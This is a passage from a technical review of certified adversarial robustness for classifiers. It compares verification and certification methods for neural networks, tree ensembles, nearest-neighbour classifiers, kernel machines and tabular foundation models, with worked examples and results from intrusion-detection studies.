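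Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress at large radii has stalled. They retuned four training methods for CIFAR-10 and found that at 8/255 the oldest were still competitive with the newest. They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set, which inflates the results. Andriushchenko and Hein chose their settings on held-out training data, so the table may slightly favour the networks. The table also compares trees from 2019 with networks that benefited from several more years of research.

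Certifying these networks still takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the candidate networks from one training method at radius 2/255, and 1,585 hours on those from another. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks came out best.

### What network verifiers can handle

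α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple baseline, which runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching, solved 1,551.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, far more than the number of leaves in any tree ensemble in the verification literature, but size alone is a poor indicator of difficulty. Some of the problems for that network let the attacker change only one pixel, and the vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers. The organisers also select problems to suit a time limit, so the 94% success rate doesn't generalise to arbitrary networks and radii.

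A harder test used six networks trained for certification, with 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems. It did worst on a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, where it certified 60.3% of images and left 14.3% undecided, so that network's robust test error could be anywhere from 25% to 40%.

Rounding is a bigger problem for networks than for tree ensembles, because a network rounds in every layer while an ensemble rounds only in the final sum. A network's result can also depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The organisers rewrote their rules on counterexamples for 2026 because two tools could give opposite answers near a decision boundary and both be counted as correct. A counterexample whose output misses the target by up to 0.0001 now earns points but can't be used to penalise a tool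 that claimed a proof.

### Networks with a built-in certificate

Some neural networks, like large-spread tree ensembles, are designed so that certifying them takes little computation. In an l-infinity-distance network, each neuron outputs the l-infinity distance between its inputs and a stored list of weights, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than ε, the neuron's output can't change by more than ε either. The same holds for every later layer, so this bound doesn't grow with depth.

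Each class score can move by at most ε, so the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) explains that an input is therefore robust at ε whenever half the gap between the top two scores exceeds ε. If those scores are 3.0 and 2.4, the certified radius is 0.3. Computing it takes one run of the network, with no branching or solver. But the radius may be smaller than r*, because the rule assumes that both scores move as far as they can.

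A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. SortNet is another 1-Lipschitz network, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the idea to networks with one to two billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks' layers are built from rotations and reflections, which preserve straight-line distance, so the certificates are for l2 changes.

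### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, because it only needs to run the model. It defines a new, smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input and outputs the class that the original model predicts most often. If that class has probability p > 1/2 under noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed prediction can't change within an l2 radius of

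$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that moving the input by a distance r can lower the probability at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - r/σ), and this stays above one half as long as r is below R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a network, so the verifier estimates it. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) gives the procedure for an ensemble of networks. The verifier uses a first batch of noisy copies of the input to pick the likely class, and a second batch to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. It abstains if the bound is not above one half.

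The certificate can therefore be wrong with a small, chosen probability, unlike the other certificates in this report. The number of samples also limits the radius. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only 0.62, and 100,000 copies raise this to 0.95. Some variants need less computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests one on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

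Certifying an ensemble of decision stumps doesn't require sampling. If the noise is independent for each feature, the features' contributions to the score are also independent, and a program can compute the distribution of their sum one feature at a time. Horváth, Müller and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2022, which makes the certificate deterministic.

The altered example, in which tree C is a stump, can be worked out by hand. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), x1 falls to 0.4 or below with probability 15.9%, and x2 rises above 0.65 with probability 6.7%. The score is positive when both happen, which has probability 1.06%. The other way to get a positive score, which requires x1 above 0.9, adds almost nothing. The negative class therefore has probability p = 0.989, and the certified l2 radius is 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23.

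But the original ensemble's prediction flips at an l2 distance of 0.18, when x1 falls by 0.1 and x2 rises by 0.15. The certificate still holds because it covers only the smoothed classifier. A bank that smooths its credit model to get a certificate therefore also has to use the smoothed model for its decisions.

The output of a single ordinary tree can depend on several features jointly, so the feature-by-feature calculation no longer works without changes, but sampling still works.

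Smoothing with Gaussian noise suits l2 changes much better than l-infinity ones. A change of 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 size of 1.74. A change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels of a digit has an l2 size of 8.4. To certify that, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would need noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 on pixels that run from 0 to 1, which would leave almost nothing of the digit. Smoothing scales well at the l2 radii it can reach. On ImageNet, a smoothed network trained on attacks certifies 45% of images at radius 1 and 28% at radius 2, according to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

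### The missing comparison on tables

Image benchmarks favour networks. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels and can recognise a shape wherever it appears, while each split in a tree tests only one pixel. Andriushchenko and Hein added copies of the training images shifted by one pixel to compensate for some of this. In a table, a single column such as income or age is often informative by itself, so a threshold on it makes sense.

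Andriushchenko and Hein wrote in 2019 that their method was meant mainly for tabular data, and that they used images only because research on robust networks had no established tabular benchmarks. The 2026 VNN-COMP problems still come mostly from images and control systems. A few have inputs that trees could also use, such as the five measurements in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, but the competition includes no tree ensembles.

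Few studies certify both kinds of model on the same tabular dataset. Neither kind is clearly more accurate on tabular data, so many developers could reasonably choose either. A fair test would require training both for the same perturbation radius, scaling the features the same way, and reporting the attack's lower bound on robust error and the verification time along with the certified error.

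## What do exact bounds reveal about the robustness of trees and other models?

A model that is easy to certify can still be easy to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models in 2016, using an integer program to compute exact radii for the tree ensembles, and found that the ensembles were the most fragile of the seven. But when Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied the same program to tree-based network intrusion detectors, it proved that almost no attack within a fairly large radius could evade them. Robustness depends heavily on the data and on which features the attacker can change.

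### Seven models on two digits

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would flip each prediction under each of the four distances.

| Model | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, l1 penalty on the weights | 1.5% | exact |
| Linear, l2 penalty on the weights | 1.5% | exact |
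| Boosted trees | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 0.20% | exact |
| Maxout network | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | from attacks |
| Kernel machine (Gaussian) | 0.25% | from attacks |

The maxout network is a small neural network with two units, one per class, each of which outputs the largest of 30 weighted sums. The kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples.

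The tree ensembles misclassified only four or five of the 1,990 test images, yet they were the least robust models under all four distances. Negligible l1 or l2 changes were enough to fool them. The kernel machine appeared to be the hardest to fool, and the two networks performed about equally well.

Part of this ranking is unproven. An attack gives only an upper bound on r*, so the three-layer network and the kernel machine may be more fragile than they looked, possibly even more fragile than the trees. Proving that one model is more robust than another requires a lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second. The exact values for the linear models and the maxout network provide the lower bounds, so the trees were provably more fragile than at least one kind of neural network.

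### Fragile without being locally linear

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are easy to fool because they are locally linear, meaning that their output changes almost in proportion to a small change in the input. A linear score adds up one term per feature, so an attacker can combine many tiny effects. With 784 pixels and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction moves the score by about 0.78.

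On this account, strongly nonlinear models should resist attack, and the Gaussian kernel machine seemed to confirm it. A tree ensemble's score is constant within each cell and jumps at the thresholds, so it is about as far from locally linear as a model can be. Yet Kantchelian and colleagues pointed out that boosted trees were even easier to fool than networks.

Trees can be fragile for a different reason. Crossing a threshold in a tree has its full effect however small the change to the input, whereas in a linear model half the change has half the effect. Ordinary training also puts many thresholds very close to the data.

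The trees therefore show that adversarial examples don't require local linearity, though linearity may still be a major cause of fragility in networks.

Even among linear models, robustness varies with how the weights are spread. The model with the l1 penalty, which concentrates weight on a few pixels, was much more fragile than the one with the l2 penalty. Suppose two models with weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both give an input a score of 1. The l-infinity radius is 0.5 for both. But the l1 radius is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, because in the first the attacker can put the whole perturbation on a feature with weight 2.

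### Certified intrusion detectors

Zaro trained a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees to recognise attacks in CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. Each row describes one flow, an exchange between two machines, with 82 features such as packet sizes and timings. Zaro set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would trigger an alarm.

The attacker could change 42 of the features, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's machine sends and when. The victim's replies and most protocol details stayed fixed. Distances were measured in l-infinity, after taking logarithms and dividing by each feature's standard deviation. On that scale, a radius of 0.2 lets a typical changeable feature grow by a factor of about 1.9, and a radius of 0.5 by a factor of about 5.

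For each attack flow, the integer program searched for a permitted change that would bring the score below the alarm threshold. It kept whole-number features whole and kept each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. If no solution existed, the flow counted as certified. Zaro checked up to 200 flows from each of six attack families in each of five runs:

| Radius | Forest: detection under attack | XGBoost: detection under attack |
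|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The ranges reflect 49 undecided cases, in which the solver ran out of time or returned a solution that didn't fool the real model. The solver found 55 genuine evasions in total.

Two neural detectors did much worse at the larger radius, where attacks cut the detection rate to 18.7% for a convolutional network and 66.7% for a transformer. The comparison is sound because it sets a lower bound on the trees' robustness against an upper bound on the networks'. The samples of flows weren't identical, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. On these data, the trees were clearly more robust than the networks, the reverse of the apparent ranking on digits.

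A certificate only covers small variations on attacks that the detector already recognises. When Zaro retrained the models with one attack family left out, the forest detected 76.2% of flows from the missing family on average, and XGBoost only 40.2%. XGBoost did especially badly on scans for open ports, catching about 10% of them when they were left out of training. A detector with a certified detection rate of 100% may therefore still miss many attacks of a new kind.

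### Why another attack fooled XGBoost so often

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, published results the same month that look like a contradiction. At a radius of 0.5, their attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. Random noise of the same size changed 26.1%. But the two experiments differed in almost every respect:

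| | Zaro | Nassiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | CIC-IDS2017, corrected | N-BaIoT |
| Features the attacker can change | 42 of 82 | all 114 |
| Unit of distance | standard deviations of log values | standard deviations of raw values |
| Training rows | about 121,000 | 2,000 |
| XGBoost model | 300 trees of depth 8 | default settings |
| Successful attack | attack flow drops below the alarm threshold | any correct prediction changes |

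The dataset can't be the whole explanation, because Nassiri and colleagues also tested XGBoost on a version of CIC-IDS2017. At a radius of 0.3, their attack changed at least 38.5% of the model's correct predictions.

The features seem more important. Zaro suggests, without having tested it, that the trees rely heavily on features the attacker can't change, such as statistics on the victim's replies. The study by Nassiri and colleagues offers some support for this. Before training, they removed seven features from CIC-IDS2017 because each could separate attacks from harmless traffic with over 97% accuracy by itself. Four of the seven describe packets sent back by the victim. The attacker in their study could change every remaining feature, while Zaro's models could use reply statistics that the attacker couldn't alter.

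The same radius can also allow different amounts of change, depending on how features are scaled. Network features often have a few enormous values, which inflate the standard deviation. If a typical flow has 10 packets but the standard deviation is 1,000, a radius of 0.5 standard deviations on the raw scale allows 500 extra packets, 50 times the typical count. Taking logarithms before standardizing greatly reduces this effect.

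The two results are compatible because Zaro proved robustness against a restricted attacker, while Nassiri and colleagues demonstrated fragility against an almost unrestricted one. The latter caution that some of their altered rows may not correspond to traffic a real attacker could send. Running Zaro's integer program again with all 82 features changeable would show how much of the robustness comes from the features the attacker could not change.

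### What attacks miss when there is no exact bound

Some attacks are so badly suited to trees that they make a fragile model look almost invulnerable. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) tested three attacks on tree ensembles that detect phishing links and network intrusions. They measured robustness by average accuracy as the radius grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations:

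| Data and model | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Intrusions, forest | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| Intrusions, XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |

ZOO nudges each feature slightly and uses the change in the model's output to estimate which direction to move in. In a tree ensemble, a slight nudge usually crosses no threshold. At the input (0.5, 0.5) in the running example, moving either feature by 0.01 leaves the score at -4.5, so ZOO would have no direction to follow. More computation doesn't help. On the phishing data, ten times as many steps didn't change the result for XGBoost. Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that help, so it can cross thresholds.

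The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two models. On phishing links, XGBoost looks more robust than the forest under ZOO and far less robust under Square Attack. The lower figures are only upper bounds on robustness, and a better attack could lower them further, although Rajhans and Khawarey describe them as the models' genuine vulnerability.

The same uncertainty affects defences. After the researchers retrained the phishing XGBoost model on examples from Square Attack, its score against that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. Without a lower bound, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from a larger r* and how much comes from Square Attack working less well on the retrained model.

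In Zaro's study, by contrast, the attacks gave detection rates close to the exact limit. A search that raises or lowers one feature at a time by the full radius left the forest with 99.7% detection at 0.5, while the exact upper limit was 99.3%. The difference is small, but it means the search found fewer than half of the evasions. A second search, which tries values on both sides of the forest's thresholds, matched the exact limit.

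At a radius of 0.2, the threshold-based search left both models with 99.7% detection, slightly below the certified minimums of 99.8% and 100.0%. No attack can succeed on a flow with a valid certificate, so the two calculations must have used different flows, applied different constraints or differed in how they treated flows that the detector missed from the start. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion.

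### Nearest neighbours: exact bounds in polynomial time

A nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) stores its training examples and gives each new input the class of the closest one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) showed that the exact r* of a 1-NN classifier can be computed in polynomial time, unlike that of a tree ensemble or a ReLU network.

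To flip the prediction, the attacker must bring the input closer to some example of another class than to every example of its own class. For each example of another class, the inputs that meet this condition make up a single convex region with flat sides. Finding the nearest point in such a region is a quadratic program, a standard problem with fast algorithms. There is at most one region per training example, whereas a tree ensemble's prediction can flip in exponentially many cells.

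For example, let the input be (0.5, 0.5), with a negative example N at (0.5, 0.2) and a positive example P at (0.9, 0.5). The input is 0.3 from N and 0.4 from P in l2 distance, so it is negative. The boundary is the line halfway between N and P, and its distance from the input is

$$\frac{0.4^2 - 0.3^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.07$$

where 0.5 is the distance between N and P. Adding a second negative example at (0.5, 0.8) makes the attacker's task harder, because the altered input must now be closer to P than to both negative examples:

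| Method | One negative example | Two negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap between the distances (lower bound) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One pair of examples at a time (lower bound) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Quadratic program (exact) | 0.07 | 0.0875 |
| Moving straight towards P (attack) | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |

An earlier paper claimed that the best attack always moves straight towards a training example. The first column is a counterexample, and Wang and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large. They also made the exact method practical by skipping targets and constraints that couldn't affect the answer. With 6,000 training examples, a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one quadratic program, while their algorithm solved the whole set of these programs in 3 seconds.

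Exact computation becomes hard again when the classifier takes a vote among the K nearest examples, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with K. Wang and colleagues give a lower bound that is fast to compute for any K. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) derives such a bound for classifiers that use a Mahalanobis distance, which weights and combines the features through a matrix.

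These classifiers can also be robust. On both handwritten digits and clothing images, Wang and colleagues found that plain 1-NN had a lower robust error than a convolutional network. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, replaced the stored training set with a smaller set of learned examples, called prototypes. On digits, their classifier had better l2 guarantees than neural networks, and at large radii its guarantees were also better than those of networks with randomized smoothing.

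The difficulty of computing the exact radius depends on how the classifier itself measures distance. Voráček and Hein prove that if it uses l2, the radius can be computed in polynomial time for l1, l2 and l-infinity attackers. If it uses l1, the problem is polynomial only for l-infinity attackers and NP-hard for the other two. If it uses l-infinity, the problem is NP-hard for all three.

Pixel distances are a poor measure of similarity for photographs, which limits the accuracy of all these classifiers. Voráček and Hein therefore also tried a distance computed from a neural network's internal features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) also runs the vote on a network's representations instead of the raw input. But a radius in those representations doesn't directly give a radius in pixels, because a small change to the pixels may change the representation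 a lot.

### Kernel machines: sound bounds, but mostly attack results

Certified radii also exist for kernel machines, including support vector machines (SVMs), which are kernel machines trained to separate the classes by a wide margin. A simple certificate follows from a theorem in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). Suppose the similarity between two inputs depends only on their distance c, through a decreasing function f(c). Changing the input by at most c can then change the score by at most

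$$\|w\|\,\sqrt{2f(0) - 2f(c)}$$

where ‖w‖ is the size of the model's weight vector in the kernel's feature space. The prediction is safe as long as this is smaller than the current score (ignoring its sign). With the Gaussian kernel f(c) = exp(-c²/2σ²), σ = 1, a score of 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, the certified l2 radius is about 0.52.

(The theorem states an equality, but only the upper bound holds in general. If w is the feature vector of the input itself, the score is already at its maximum, yet the formula still allows it to rise. A certificate needs only the upper bound.)

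This bound is often loose, because it allows movements in feature space that no real input can produce. More elaborate verifiers analyze the kernel in more detail. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) covers linear, polynomial, sigmoid and Gaussian kernels. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) introduces SAVer, which certified a much larger share of inputs for SVMs than the verifier DeepPoly did for neural networks. This doesn't prove that SVMs are more robust, since SAVer may be the tighter verifier.

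The broadest recent comparison, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), measures accuracy under attack but provides no certificates. On several image and tabular datasets, kernel machines usually lost accuracy more slowly than neural networks as the attack radius grew. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, with an l-infinity radius of 40/255, a kernel version of logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while a convolutional network trained on adversarial examples kept 28.0%.

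But two other Gaussian kernel machines, an SVM and one trained with squared loss, kept only 16.2% and 12.5% on the same task, so the advantage doesn't come from the kernel alone. The logistic version was also less accurate than most of the other models on unaltered images. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis that found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and they attribute their own better results to the Laplacian kernel and to careful tuning of the Gaussian one.

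Attacks that follow the gradient can make a model look more robust than it is. This happened with fast approximations to kernel machines that use randomly chosen features. With the Laplacian kernel, these approximations looked very robust to gradient-based attacks, but an attack that only queries the model's output substantially reduced their accuracy. Their gradients were misleading, much as ZOO's estimates are for trees. The researchers found no sign of this problem in the full kernel machines, but they acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines.

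### Tabular foundation models: no certificates in these studies

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, is trained in advance on a large collection of tables. To make predictions on a new table, it takes labelled rows as context instead of being retrained. Existing robustness results for these models come from tests with attacks and corrupted data.

Nassiri and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL with the attack that fooled XGBoost, and it had similar success. On N-BaIoT, it beat random noise by up to 54 percentage points for TabPFN-2.5, 51 for TabICL and 52 for XGBoost. This comparison matters because any large change can sometimes fool TabICL. On CIC-IDS2017 at a radius of 0.5, random noise fooled it almost as often as the attack did.

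Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that attacks built on tabular foundation models also work on random forests and XGBoost. A successful attack gives an upper bound on r* for the tree ensemble, because the attacker can run the trees on the altered input to check that the prediction changes. Djilani also made the foundation models more robust by replacing some context rows with attacked versions, without changing the weights.

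*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of corruption. TabPFN had the higher average accuracy under all eight, by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points. But it was already 2.6 points ahead on clean data, so most of this lead isn't evidence of extra robustness. These averages also don't measure the smallest change that flips a prediction.

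Randomized smoothing could in principle certify a smoothed version of such a model, but the certified radius would cover only changes to the input, not to the context. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of 2,000 context rows and made TabPFN-2.5 classify 96% of the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 as harmless when they carried a chosen marker.

### How close the boundary lies to the data

The results for nearest neighbours suggest a more general explanation for fragility than local linearity. If a training example is at distance D from the closest training example of another class, 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least D/2 around it. This follows from the half-gap bound above, since the example is at distance zero from itself. The 1-NN boundary can therefore be very close to a training example only if a training example of another class is also close.

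Ordinary tree training offers no such guarantee, because two images that are far apart overall may have almost the same value at the pixel a tree splits on. Training that accounts for an attacker can make boosted trees far more robust, as Chen and colleagues showed on the digits 2 and 6. Fragility on that task therefore came mostly from how the trees had been trained, not from an unavoidable property of tree ensembles.

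This explanation is incomplete. The guarantee for 1-NN covers only training examples, and a new input may lie much closer to the boundary. The explanation also doesn't show why ordinary training leaves neural networks with boundaries so close to the data. Local linearity remains a possible reason for that.
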